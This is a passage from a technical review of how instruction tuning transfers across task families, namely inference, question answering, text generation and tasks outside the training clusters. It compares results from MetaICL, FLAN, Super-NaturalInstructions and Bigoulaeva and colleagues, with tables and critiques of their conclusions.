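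On QNLI, which was not in the main mixture, the same models averaged 61.7, below the 66.3 of the models with no NLI training. Two of the three runs were lower, by 4.6 and 9.3 points, and the third was level. This is only suggestive, because the two sets of models may have been trained on different amounts of data from each task. But it fits with the table above. Training on three-answer inference seems to help with more three-answer inference, and it may make models worse at judging whether a sentence answers a question.

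### Transfer that runs one way

Newer models also show this kind of difference between the two directions of transfer. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 and Mistral models 751 times on eight types of question that GPT-5-mini had generated from scientific texts. Their main collection was 110 papers on motor control. All eight types came from the same collection, so they differed mainly in what they asked, whereas MNLI and QNLI also differ in where their texts come from.

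Every run had 6,000 examples, split equally among the question types in the mixture, and the target type was always absent. Adding one type therefore always meant fewer examples of the others. Siboni and Rostami fitted a simple model to the results in which each type adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_{S} \beta_{S \to T}\, z_S + \varepsilon$$

Here $y_T(M)$ is the accuracy on target $T$ after training on mixture $M$, $\mu_T$ is a constant for the target, $z_S$ is 1 if question type $S$ is in the mixture and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. The effect of $S$ on $T$ is $\beta_{S \to T}$, which can differ from $\beta_{T \to S}$. They report each effect relative to that of an average question type.

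Replacing an average question type with definitions in Qwen3-32B's training data raised its accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, by 5.3 points, but replacing an average type with multi-hop questions lowered its accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. In 14 of the 28 pairs of question types, the two types' effects on each other clearly differed on Qwen3-32B. The same was true of 13 pairs on a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. In three pairs on Qwen3-32B and four on the Mistral model, training on one type improved accuracy on the other, but the reverse lowered it.

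Training on critiques of a study's methods lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by almost 10 points compared with training on an average task type, although critiques and multi-hop questions are both open-ended reasoning tasks about the same papers. Qwen3-32B rose only from 20 to 22 per cent on multi-hop questions when trained on all seven other types, but reached 34 per cent when critiques and two other types were left out.

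The models' makers had already tuned them, and answers were judged correct by an automatic measure of their similarity to generated reference answers. The effects also changed on a second collection, of cancer abstracts, which had far fewer test items. The results are therefore weak evidence about NLI, but they make it more plausible that QNLI helps MNLI but MNLI does not help QNLI. They also show why one average for "related tasks" can mislead, since it may combine a related task that helps with one that harms.

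### Question answering, inside and outside the family

Min and colleagues varied the whole training set instead of adding one task. Their model was GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI base model with 770 million parameters. In one pair of experiments, they trained it on either 37 question-answering tasks or 33 tasks of other kinds, then tested it on the same 22 new question-answering tasks. In another pair, they trained it on either 43 classification tasks or 37 tasks of other kinds, then tested it on the same 20 new classification tasks. They trained every model for 30,000 steps.

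For each training set, the researchers tuned a zero-shot model, which learned from one item at a time, and MetaICL, which was given 16 solved examples before each item in both training and testing. To reduce the influence of lucky examples, they drew five different sets of 16 for each target task and averaged the scores.

Without instructions, an NLI item consisted only of its two texts, and the model chose between the dataset's own label words, such as "entailment" and "not_entailment". In the zero-shot test, it had to infer the task from the form of the item and the labels. Inferring the task is harder than following an instruction and may depend more on having seen similar items in training.

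They also scored most methods with a reversed procedure, which they call the channel method. The usual procedure picks the answer that is most probable given the input, while the channel method picks the answer that makes the input most probable. For a sentiment task, it compares the probability of the review after "positive" with its probability after "negative". Models score differently under the two procedures, so comparing the results helps check whether a finding depends on the scoring.

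The table gives accuracy for question answering and macro-F1 for classification.

| Target family | Test | Untuned | Trained outside the family | Trained inside the family | Inside minus outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Zero-shot | 40.2 | 36.0 | 45.7 | +9.7 |
| Question answering | 16 examples | 40.1 | 38.5 | 46.0 | +7.5 |
| Question answering | Zero-shot, reversed | 38.7 | 36.4 | 42.1 | +5.7 |
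| Question answering | 16 examples, reversed | 40.8 | 41.9 | 44.9 | +3.0 |
| Classification | Zero-shot | 34.2 | 36.8 | 37.3 | +0.5 |
| Classification | 16 examples | 37.4 | 38.1 | 43.4 | +5.3 |
| Classification | Zero-shot, reversed | 37.3 | 42.2 | 40.9 | −1.3 |
| Classification | 16 examples, reversed | 46.3 | 50.6 | 50.7 | +0.1 |

For question answering, training on tasks from the same family makes a clear difference under all four procedures. In the zero-shot test, training on other question-answering tasks raised the score by 5.5 points over the untuned model, while training on anything else lowered it by 4.2. The strong claim predicts this pattern. The only gain from training outside the family was 1.1 points, with 16 examples and reversed scoring.

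The model trained on other question-answering tasks scored 45.7 without any examples of the target task. Fine-tuning the untuned model directly on 16 examples of each question-answering target gave a lower average of 41.8.

Leakage doesn't explain much of this. WinoGrande appears in both the training and target lists for question answering, under two names, but it is only one of 22 targets, so even a 20-point boost on it would raise the average by less than a point. A more serious concern is that some targets share a dataset. OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, appears in three versions, so whatever helps with it counts three times.

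Training on unrelated tasks probably harmed GPT-2 Large partly because of its size. It is far smaller than the models that Wei and colleagues found to improve on held-out tasks after instruction tuning. A larger model might still benefit from related tasks without being harmed by unrelated ones.

With 16 solved examples in the prompt, the penalty for training only on tasks from other clusters fell from 4.2 points in the zero-shot test to 1.6. This makes sense if training on a related task helps partly by teaching the model what the new task is. The examples would supply some of the same information, leaving training with less to add.

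### Classification, where the family hardly matters

Classification shows no such consistent difference. Training on other classification tasks, rather than on tasks outside the family, adds half a point in the zero-shot test and nothing under reversed scoring. The only larger gain is 5.3 points, for MetaICL with ordinary scoring. Training outside the family still beat the untuned model under all four procedures, by 0.7 to 4.9 points, which contradicts the strong claim for classification.

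A likely reason is that the classification family is so broad. It covers any task with a fixed set of labels, and its 43 training tasks include sentiment, spam detection, hate speech, paraphrase, grammaticality and several NLI datasets. The target tasks are just as varied, from classifying the sentiment of lines of poetry to fact-checking claims about the climate. Spam detection and climate fact-checking, for example, are only loosely related, since they share an answer format but not much else.

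The contrast is sharper on targets whose subject matter was absent from training. On those question-answering tasks, the zero-shot model scored 71.2 after inside training and 40.3 after outside training. On the classification tasks, it scored 28.0 after inside training and 28.6 after outside training, both below the untuned model's 32.6. These averages cover only some of the targets, and a few unusual datasets may explain the 31-point gap for question answering, since it is much larger than the overall gap of 9.7 points.

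### Inference and paraphrase in MetaICL

Min and colleagues tested NLI and paraphrase detection only after training on data that excluded the family being tested, so their results don't show what a related task from the same family would add. However, the training set for the NLI test included four paraphrase datasets, and the training set for the paraphrase test included all eight NLI datasets.

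| Target family | Test | Untuned | Trained outside the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | Zero-shot | 25.5 | 40.7 |
| NLI | 16 examples | 34.0 | 49.0 |
| NLI | 16 examples, reversed | 39.9 | 54.6 |
| Paraphrase | Zero-shot | 34.2 | 30.6 |
| Paraphrase | 16 examples | 33.7 | 33.1 |
| Paraphrase | 16 examples, reversed | 45.4 | 52.2 |

NLI scores rose by about 15 points in all three tests. Some of that gain was easy to achieve, because the untuned model, with a macro-F1 of 25.5, probably gave the same answer nearly every time. The overlap involving SICK also inflates the average a little. Paraphrase detection did not improve under ordinary scoring, even though training included eight NLI datasets.

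The model did learn something useful for paraphrase, but the gain didn't show under ordinary scoring. With two equally common answers, a model that always gives the same one gets a macro-F1 of 33.3. MetaICL averaged 33.1, and its average over the worst of the five example sets was also 33.1, so it most likely gave the same answer whatever the examples were. Under reversed scoring, the same kind of training raised the score from 45.4 to 52.2. Every small or negative transfer result in this literature, including the drops on QNLI, therefore needs careful interpretation.

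### What belonging to a family is worth

The MetaICL results may not carry over to instruction tuning. In a smaller experiment with 32 training tasks and 12 targets, Min and colleagues added written instructions. With about eight instructions per training task, the zero-shot model improved from 35.7 to 37.1, and MetaICL from 40.4 to 43.2. With one instruction per task, the zero-shot model fell to 32.6. This experiment didn't compare training inside and outside a task family, so it's possible that instructions would close part of the gap on question answering by telling the model what the task is.

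The weak claim so far has its best support in question answering, where training on related tasks raised GPT-2 Large's scores by 3 to 10 points. For NLI in Llama-2 13B, one related task added between 0 and about 5 points, and clusters outside NLI added more than twice as much. For classification, the benefit depended on the scoring and was usually close to zero.

These results do not rank the task families, because the experiments differ in other ways. The question-answering result comes from replacing an entire training set of more than 30 tasks, and the NLI result from adding a single dataset to a broad mixture. Llama-2 13B is also about 17 times the size of GPT-2 Large. A related task may matter less once a capable model has had varied training, whatever the family. Distinguishing this from a real difference between families would require comparing training inside and outside each of several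 families on one large model, with instructions and more than three runs.

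## Does the same pattern hold for text generation?

Instruction tuning appears to help far more with text generation than with inference, largely because the base model hardly attempts generation tasks without solved examples. FLAN's scores on translation and on describing data in words were 13 to 51 points higher than its base model's, although the training mixture had nothing from the cluster under test. Most of that gap disappears when the base model gets a few solved examples.

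### What a score near zero means

A base model may be able to do a generation task and still score close to zero. Suppose the reference is "The restaurant serves cheap Italian food", and the model writes exactly that but then carries on for another 54 words. In its usual form, ROUGE-1 combines the share of reference words that appear in the output (all six) with the share of output words that match the reference (6 of 60):

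$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 0.18$$

A perfect answer followed by rambling therefore scores 18 out of 100. This can't happen in an NLI test that compares the probabilities of the permitted answers, because the model doesn't have to stop generating at the right point.

In CommonGen, a model must write a sentence that uses a given set of words. LaMDA-PT scored 3.9 with no examples and 56.7 with three, so it already had the ability, and its score with examples is the better baseline.

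Mehri and Shwartz (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Generative Models with Instruction Tuning*, point out two other faults of word overlap. A correct output gets a low score if its wording differs from the reference, and a single number hides qualities such as faithfulness to the source.

### Translation and table-to-text without training on either

Wei and colleagues tuned one copy of LaMDA-PT without the translation cluster and another without the table-to-text cluster, whose tasks turn structured data or a list of words into sentences. They didn't test summarisation because most summarisation datasets have inputs longer than FLAN's limit of 1,024 tokens.

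The table gives BLEU for translation and ROUGE-1 for the last four tasks. FLAN's scores are averages over templates.

| Task | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, 3 or 5 examples | FLAN, no examples | FLAN, 9 to 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 | 33.9 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 38.0 |
| English to German | 7.7 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 26.8 |
| German to English | 20.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 | 40.6 |
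| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 20.5 |
| Romanian to English | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 | 38.2 |
| CommonGen | 3.9 | 56.7 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| DART | 11.3 | 56.0 | 45.5 | 57.9 |
| E2ENLG | 6.2 | 56.7 | 44.8 | 59.1 |
| WebNLG | 13.9 | 68.3 | 50.6 | 68.5 |

Without examples, FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on all ten tasks, but LaMDA-PT with examples beat FLAN without them on seven. The two scored about the same on translation, and FLAN was more than 10 points behind on average on table-to-text. On the five main NLI datasets, by contrast, examples hardly helped LaMDA-PT, and FLAN still beat it.

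The comparison is a little unfair to FLAN, which was given no solved examples. Examples show a model how long the answer should be and how the reference writers phrased things, and matching the references in these ways raises ROUGE scores. FLAN was furthest behind on WebNLG and gained 18 points there once it got examples too, which fits this explanation. Wei and colleagues also suggest that examples help most on tasks with complex outputs because the examples make the format clear.

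When both models get examples, FLAN leads on eight of the ten tasks, but only by about 1 point on average. It also had two to five times as many examples as LaMDA-PT, which could explain such a small lead. These results therefore give little evidence that tuning on other clusters made the model better at translating or describing data. Tuning did make the model carry out requests given without examples, which is useful in itself and enough to refute the strong claim about scores.

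Pretraining seems to limit how well FLAN translates. The model averaged 37 BLEU when translating into English and 25 when translating out of it. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining text that was about 90 per cent English and to a word-piece vocabulary built for English. BLEU scores aren't strictly comparable between target languages, but the 20-point gap between the two Romanian directions is hard to explain by the metric.

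Both copies of FLAN were also trained to generate text. The copy tested on table-to-text was still trained on translation and summarisation, and the reversed templates turned some classification datasets into generation tasks. FLAN's results therefore can't show whether a model trained only on classification would learn to generate text.

### Summarisation with no summarisation in training

Bigoulaeva and colleagues provide the missing summarisation test with Gigaword, in which the model summarises a piece of news in a headline. Gigaword came from a cluster that they left out of training entirely. They also tested four tasks from two clusters they trained on, table-to-text and translation, with one trained task and one held-out task from each.

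The table gives the averages for Llama-2 13B over three runs, in BLEU for translation and ROUGE-1 for the rest.

| Task | Cluster in training? | Base, no examples | Base, real examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | Yes | 3.3 | 62.4 | 67.4 |
| CommonGen | Yes | 7.2 | 41.8 | 43.3 |
| English–German | Yes | 2.7 | 12.6 | 33.2 |
| English–Romanian | Yes | 5.3 | 19.2 | 32.3 |
| Gigaword | No | 0.4 | 31.3 | 21.3 |

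On Gigaword, tuning on other clusters raised the score from almost nothing to 21.3, so the strong claim fails for summarisation as well. But the base model with real examples scored 10 points higher than the tuned model. The gap was consistent across runs. The tuned model scored between 21.1 and 21.4 in all three, and the base model with examples never fell below 31. Llama-2 7B showed a similar gap, scoring 21.1 after tuning and 28.6 with examples.

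Two explanations are possible. The tuned model may summarise less well than the base model, or it may write sound summaries that don't look like headlines. Human ratings of the two sets of summaries would distinguish these explanations. ROUGE-1 can't, because a full sentence of 20 words loses many points against an eight-word reference even if it is accurate.

On the other four tasks, the tuned model beat the base model with examples, both on the held-out task in each cluster and on the trained one. This fits the weak claim, and FLAN's results strengthen the case a little. FLAN, trained without the table-to-text cluster, was 2 points behind its base model with examples on CommonGen and 10 behind on DART. Tuned Llama-2, whose training included that cluster, was 1.5 and 5 points ahead on the same two tasks. However, the two experiments used different models and prompts, and Llama-2 was tuned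 on one of the two tasks.

The translation rows are less trustworthy, although they look like stronger support. Llama-2 13B scored 12.6 on English–German with real examples. When Bigoulaeva and colleagues replaced those with examples written by one of their tuned models, the same base model scored 25.5. Machine-written examples are unlikely to teach a model more German than real ones, so the lower score probably reflects a prompt that worked badly. Even the stronger baseline can therefore underestimate what a base model can do.

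These results don't measure how much training on a related task helps with generation. Measuring that would require a second model, trained on a mixture that includes another summarisation dataset and tested on Gigaword like the first. Bigoulaeva and colleagues built such pairs of mixtures only for NLI.

### Twelve unseen categories

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is the widest test of generation on unseen types of task. Eighty-eight contributors assembled 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Each task has a written definition and a few examples of good and bad answers. The definitions average 57 words, compared with 8 for FLAN's instructions.

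The researchers held out twelve categories. Six have short answers that are right or wrong, including textual entailment (another name for NLI), coreference and cause-and-effect questions. The other six need longer or freer answers:

- writing titles
- describing data
- rewriting questions
- correcting grammar
- tagging keywords
- finding the phrase that several texts share

They also removed every training task that came from the same dataset as a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English test. They tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on these tasks and named the result Tk-Instruct.

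Wang and colleagues scored everything with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. Generation has no chance level, so they scored two methods that need no understanding as a rough substitute. One copies the input, and the other copies the answer from one of the worked examples in the prompt.

| Method | English, 119 tasks | Other languages, 35 tasks |
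|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| Copying an example's answer | 28.5 | 50.3 |
| T5, untuned | 30.2 | – |
| T0 | 32.3 | – |
| GPT-3, untuned | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| InstructGPT | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| Tk-Instruct (multilingual version for other languages) | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| Direct training on the test tasks | 74.3 | 94.0 |

In all twelve categories, Tk-Instruct beat the other models that hadn't trained directly on the test tasks, so its advantage wasn't confined to entailment and other classification tasks. It scored 12 points below a T5 trained directly on 1,000 items from each test task. Training on other categories closed 73 per cent of the gap between the better copying baseline and direct training.

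In the other languages it covered only 36 per cent. Most of those tasks are cause-and-effect questions with two possible answers, so this is close to a pure classification test. The result doesn't support the idea that unseen classification tasks are easier than unseen generation tasks, although the change of language could explain much of the shortfall.

Each prompt contained the definition and two solved examples, so these are not zero-shot results. A 3-billion-parameter version scored 54.3 with the definition and examples, but 45.0 when it was trained and tested on definitions alone. The style of the instructions may matter too. T0 was trained on eight clusters but scored barely higher than untuned T5, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because T0's prompts were too unlike their long definitions.

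As with NLI, whether the generation categories were new depends on which list of clusters is used. Bigoulaeva and colleagues class Gigaword as summarisation, but Wang and colleagues class it as title generation. Holding out title generation therefore doesn't remove everything that would count as summarisation under FLAN's list.

The overall ranking of models by ROUGE-L agreed well with human ratings. Crowdworkers compared outputs with the reference answers on ten items from each of 60 tasks, and rated Tk-Instruct's output at least as good as the reference in 77 per cent of cases. Across models, the human and ROUGE-L scores had a correlation of 0.998. But that correlation is based on a handful of model averages, so it doesn't show that ROUGE-L is reliable for a single task. If the task is to correct "She go to school every day", a model that copies the sentence unchanged scores 83, because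 five of the six words are right.

### Learning to judge text

Mehri and Shwartz trained a model to judge generated text and tested whether training on a hand-picked cluster works better than training on all the available data. Their dataset, HEAP, contains 229,104 pairs of outputs in which people had preferred one to the other. It covers 22 combinations of task and criterion, such as the grammar of an answer or the offensiveness of a reply to hate speech.

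They tuned BART-base, a model with 140 million parameters, to give each output a score $r$, using this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two outputs get equal scores and falls to 0.13 when the better one scores 2 points higher. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, because the model only has to rank a pair.

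Training on the target criterion alone gave an average accuracy of 63.2 per cent, and adding all the other criteria raised it to 68.8 per cent. Training on all the others without the target gave 54.9 per cent, not far above chance. Mehri and Shwartz then left the target out again and trained only on the other criteria in its hand-picked cluster.

| Cluster | Trained on all other criteria | Trained on the rest of the cluster |
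|---|---|---|
| Needs understanding of the context (9 criteria) | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Needs little or none (10 criteria) | 53.0 | 55.7 |
| Hate speech (9 criteria) | 56.4 | 60.3 |

The narrow hate-speech cluster gained 4 points, while the loose "understanding" cluster fell to chance. Clustering seems to help when the tasks are closely related, but much of the hate-speech gain comes from one criterion, the offensiveness of replies. Accuracy on that criterion rose from 28.5 to 45.4, which is still below chance. Without it, the cluster's gain is 2.3 points.

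Mehri and Shwartz also report gains from restricting training to criteria from a single dataset, but two of their three comparisons appear to be reversed. They report a rise from 48.7 to 53.1 for why-questions, but 53.1 is the average of their results for training on all other criteria. The higher figure for their dataset on how new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion is also the average for training on all other criteria. Narrowing the training therefore seems to have lowered accuracy in both cases.

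### Between labels and sentences

In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues directly tested transfer between classification and generation. They tuned Llama-2 7B on one dataset at a time, which is harsher than instruction tuning on a mixture. Two datasets involve writing (XSum for summaries and SocialQA for questions) and three involve labels (Amazon reviews for sentiment, PAWS for paraphrase and MNLI for inference).

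After training on 2,000 items from any of the classification datasets, the model scored almost zero on both writing tasks, even with solved examples in the prompt. It mostly wrote labels instead of summaries or questions. Training on a writing task usually did little harm to classification, and training on XSum considerably improved accuracy on MNLI.

Part of this asymmetry comes from the scoring. Yang and colleagues scored classification by comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a model that no longer tended to write labels could still do well. For generation tasks, the model had to write the text. Bigoulaeva and colleagues let their models answer freely on NLI, which may be one reason their generation-only mixture helped so little there.

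The prompts also contributed. They all began with the same row of hash signs, which may have led the model to treat a new task as the one it was trained on. When Yang and colleagues gave the tasks different openings, the model trained on Amazon reviews began to produce summaries for XSum, but it still failed on SocialQA. The model had therefore kept at least some of its ability to write.

Training on a related task could also hurt performance. Llama-2 trained on XSum did worse than the untuned model given examples on two other summarisation datasets, CNN/DailyMail and PeerRead. In contrast, training on one classification dataset improved scores on other paraphrase and inference datasets. XSum's summaries are single sentences, while CNN/DailyMail's are longer, so the model may have learned a style that suited only XSum. Including one solved example in each training prompt largely reversed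 the drop in performance, and the model then beat the untuned one on PeerRead.

This makes it risky to extend the weak claim from inference to generation. Two summarisation datasets can require different styles of text, whereas two NLI datasets with the same labels require the same answers. A model trained on only one of the summarisation datasets is not taught that the style can vary.

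## What happens on tasks that fit no training cluster?

Instruction tuning can still raise scores a lot on tasks outside FLAN's clusters, but a base model given solved examples does at least as well as the tuned model. Bigoulaeva and colleagues compared the two on six tasks that, by their classification, belong to none of the clusters. They conclude that pretraining limits what a tuned model can do, and that tuning mostly makes existing abilities easier to use. The results on the six tasks are consistent with that conclusion, but they don't show that a tuned model can never score higher than the base model with examples.

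Five of the tasks come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, and the sixth is GSM8K.

- Social IQa asks about everyday situations, for example why Jordan leaned in before telling Tracy a secret.
- Logical deduction gives clues about the order of five objects, such as books on a shelf, and asks which statement about the order is true.
- Strange stories asks about the behaviour of characters in short stories.
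- Tracking shuffled objects describes seven people who each hold an object and then swap in pairs. The model has to name what one of them holds at the end.
- Causal judgement asks whether a typical person would say that one event caused another.
- GSM8K's word problems come with four options here. In one, Mia is 40 and 16 years younger than Emma, and the model has to pick the average of their ages (48).

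### A model that writes its own examples

To follow an instruction, a model must at least recognise which task it describes and be able to do that task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tried to separate these two abilities with SampleGen, a version of the model tuned to write two solved examples before it answers. One training item is a sentence about Jennifer wanting Lindsey to drink some water, with a gap to be filled by one of the two names. The desired output is two similar puzzles with their answers, followed by "Lindsey".

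They then gave SampleGen's examples to the untuned base model. The tuned model only has to recognise the task, and the base model has to solve it. If the base model does well, it already had the ability and lacked only a clear indication of what to do.

The table gives the scores of Llama-2 13B, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Chance level | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | SampleGen's own answers | Base, SampleGen's examples | Base, real examples |
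|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | 33.3 | 36.9 | 61.1 | 62.2 | 54.1 | 63.7 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 18.9 | 26.6 | 22.2 | 21.2 | 28.7 |
| Strange stories | 50 | 37.6 | 50.2 | 45.5 | 39.8 | 52.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 14.3 | 14.6 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| GSM8K, four options | 25 | 0.7 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.2 |
| Causal judgement | 50 | 46.9 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 46.5 | 50.2 |

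The base model with real examples beat the tuned model on all six tasks, by 3 points on average and by 7 on GSM8K. SampleGen's examples gave the base model 71 per cent of the tuned model's gain on Social IQa and slightly more than the full gain on GSM8K, the two tasks where tuning had helped most. Most of the benefit of tuning on these two tasks therefore seems to have come from recognising the task.

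The result on logical deduction is less clear. With SampleGen's examples, the base model scored near chance, 5 points below the ordinary tuned model. SampleGen may have written puzzles with wrong answers, which would mislead the base model even if it could solve such puzzles.

The 50-point gain on GSM8K also overstates how much tuning improved arithmetic. Guessing among the four options would score 25, so the base model, which scored 0.7, was almost never giving one of them in a form that the exact-match scoring accepted. About half of the gain could come from learning to name an option.

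On the other three tasks, no version of the model scored convincingly above chance. The published scores for strange stories are multiples of 1/140, which suggests a test set of 140 items and a sampling error of about 4 points. On causal judgement, the base versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral all scored exactly 46.05, as did several tuned models. They probably gave the same answer to every item.

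### The trained cluster and the base model's ability

A model may score low on these tasks because its training mixture contained nothing related, or because its base model can't do the task even with examples. Both explanations predict failure on tracking shuffled objects, but they predict different results on Social IQa and GSM8K. Bigoulaeva and colleagues place these two tasks outside every cluster, yet the base model can do them when it has examples. Tuning added 24 points on Social IQa and 50 on GSM8K, which supports the second explanation and counts against the strong claim.

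The tuned model's average falls again from the related tasks to these six, which might suggest otherwise. The next table compares its averages with the base model's, in points above chance.

| Group of tasks | Tuned, no examples | Base, real examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training mixture (MNLI, SNLI, BoolQ, Winogrande) | 33.3 | 7.6 | +25.7 |
| Related to it (QNLI, StoryCloze, WSC273) | 18.6 | 13.8 | +4.8 |
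| In no cluster (the six tasks above) | 9.3 | 12.5 | −3.1 |

The base model with examples did better on the six outside tasks than on the trained ones, so the outside tasks aren't simply harder. Instead, the advantage of tuning over examples is smaller on them. On SNLI, the base model scored 37.0 with examples, close to chance, and 80.7 after tuning on a mixture that included SNLI. Being in the training mixture clearly matters when the base model can't pick up a task from examples. On tasks further from the mixture, tuning seems to help about as much as examples would.

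That is a version of the weak claim, though it rests on three small groups of dissimilar tasks. It also depends on which cluster, if any, Social IQa belongs in. *Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset as a test of commonsense reasoning about social situations, and found that training on it helped with Winograd schemas (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to) and with CoPA, which Wei and colleagues put in their commonsense cluster. By that reasoning, Social IQa is an in-cluster held-out task for any training mixture that includes commonsense data.

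GSM8K may also belong to a training cluster, because the original FLAN list includes a mathematics dataset. So the two tasks with large gains are the two whose distance from training is easiest to dispute. If both tasks did belong to training clusters, the case against the strong claim would be weaker. This would matter less to the argument that the base model's ability sets the limit, because the base model with examples matched the tuned model on both tasks.

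### From similar scores to a limit set by pretraining

Bigoulaeva and colleagues go from these scores to a general conclusion in four steps:

1. A base model with examples solves a task by extrapolating from patterns in its pretraining data. The examples indicate which patterns are relevant.
2. Across tasks, the scores of tuned models correlate with the scores of base models that get examples.
3. On the tasks outside every cluster, tuned models solve nothing that base models can't solve with examples.
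4. Tuned models therefore draw on the same pretraining data, which limits what they can do, with some added influence from the tuning data.

The support for step 1 comes from earlier research, including a finding that models reason better about numbers that appear more often in their pretraining data. Such results show that pretraining affects in-context learning, but not that it sets a limit. Bigoulaeva and colleagues cite other work suggesting that models can learn tasks from examples that pretraining didn't contain.

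For step 2, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the tasks by score under two conditions and compares the rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of task $i$. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Ordered by score, the six tasks come out the same for the tuned model and the base model with real examples, so $\rho = 1$. Chance levels account for some of this agreement, because two models that guess will both score higher with two options than with seven. After subtracting chance, the two models' rankings differ by one place on four tasks, and $\rho$ falls to 0.89, which is still high for six tasks. But on the ten other inference, commonsense and reading-comprehension test sets, most of them in the training mixture or close to it, the raw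 scores give a $\rho$ of only 0.28. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also note that tuned and base models are most alike outside the trained clusters.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't establish a ceiling, because if tuning added 20 points to every task, the ranking would stay the same and $\rho$ would still be 1. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on step 3, which covers six tasks, and no version of the model could do three of them.

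Their own experiment with different training mixtures contains a counterexample to step 3, if that step also applies to out-of-cluster tasks. With real examples, the base model scored 51.5 on QNLI, which is about chance. Without examples, the model tuned on every cluster except NLI scored 15 points higher, and it led by at least 8 points in each of the three runs. On matched MNLI, it led by 10 points.

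The base model may well have already been able to do QNLI, with a few solved examples failing to bring that ability out. Prompt tuning brought out more of LaMDA-PT's ability on RTE and CB than solved examples did. If so, the base model's score with solved examples is a poor measure of what it learned in pretraining, and the match on the other six tasks is much weaker evidence.

Meta has not published Llama-2's pretraining data, so nobody outside the company can directly check what the model saw in pretraining. Bigoulaeva and colleagues acknowledge that the data may include the test items, and they didn't check for contamination. If it does include GSM8K problems, the GSM8K scores would be weak evidence of arithmetic ability. A more serious problem is that, without the data, almost any success can count as extrapolation from something in pretraining, which makes the conclusion hard to refute.

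#### Limits of size and of answering at once

Some of the failures may be due more to model size than to pretraining data. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls a task emergent if models score near chance below a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. It lists Social IQa, logical deduction and strange stories as tasks where scores first rose above chance with LaMDA at 137 billion parameters or GPT-3 at 175 billion. Scores on causal judgement rose above chance only with PaLM, although Bigoulaeva and colleagues label that task "not emergent". Scores near chance from a 13-billion-parameter model are therefore unsurprising, and a larger model trained on similar text might do better.

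Every model in that analysis scored at chance on tracking shuffled objects. The task is hard to do in one step. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that a correct solution requires keeping a record of who holds what and updating it after each swap. The same paper notes that writing out its reasoning let Codex, an OpenAI model, outperform the average human rater on 17 of 23 hard BIG-Bench tasks. SampleGen wrote extra examples before answering, but they contained only answers, with no working. A score of 14 therefore measures the ability to answer at once, and the base model may be able to do more if it can write down the intermediate steps.

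Further training can also remove a weakness that pretraining left. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* reports that pretrained models were better at retrieving the token to the right of a given token than the one to its left. Training on the task removed this difference where theory guarantees that the model can generalise to longer inputs. As with SNLI, this was training on the target task itself, so it doesn't show that tuning on other tasks would have the same effect. But given this result, the phrase "limit set by pretraining" is too strong unless it specifies what training comes afterwards.

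### Awkward wording, neutral labels and Scottish Gaelic

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also changed the prompts, reasoning that tuned and base models should react differently to the changes if they work in fundamentally different ways. They report that the two kinds of model continued to behave alike, but their results seem to show a difference in two of the three checks.

For the check on wording, ChatGPT rewrote the Social IQa prompt in six increasingly convoluted versions. The last presents the question for "profound intellectual consideration and meticulous scrutiny".

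| Prompt for Social IQa | Tuned, no examples | Base, real examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1 | 63.7 |
| Convoluted, level 1 | 62.2 | 52.3 |
| Convoluted, level 3 | 58.5 | 48.6 |
| Convoluted, level 6 | 52.8 | 48.0 |

The mildest rewording lowered the base model's score by 11 points but didn't lower the tuned model's. The tuned model scored between 5 and 12 points higher at all six levels. Both models got worse overall, which is why Bigoulaeva and colleagues see a continued correlation, but tuning clearly made the model less sensitive to wording. The tuned model may just recognise the task more reliably, without having gained a new ability to reason about social situations.

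In the check on labels, Bigoulaeva and colleagues replaced informative words such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2". They expected a tuned model that generalises better to have an advantage here, and they report that both kinds of model got worse. They ran this test only once, with SampleGen as the tuned model. The results below are for the three outside tasks that Llama-2 could do to some extent.

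| Task | SampleGen, usual labels | SampleGen, neutral labels | Base with examples, usual labels | Base with examples, neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | 65.4 | 64.3 | 63.0 | 53.9 |
| Logical deduction | 22.3 | 26.5 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| GSM8K, four options | 49.4 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 45.8 |

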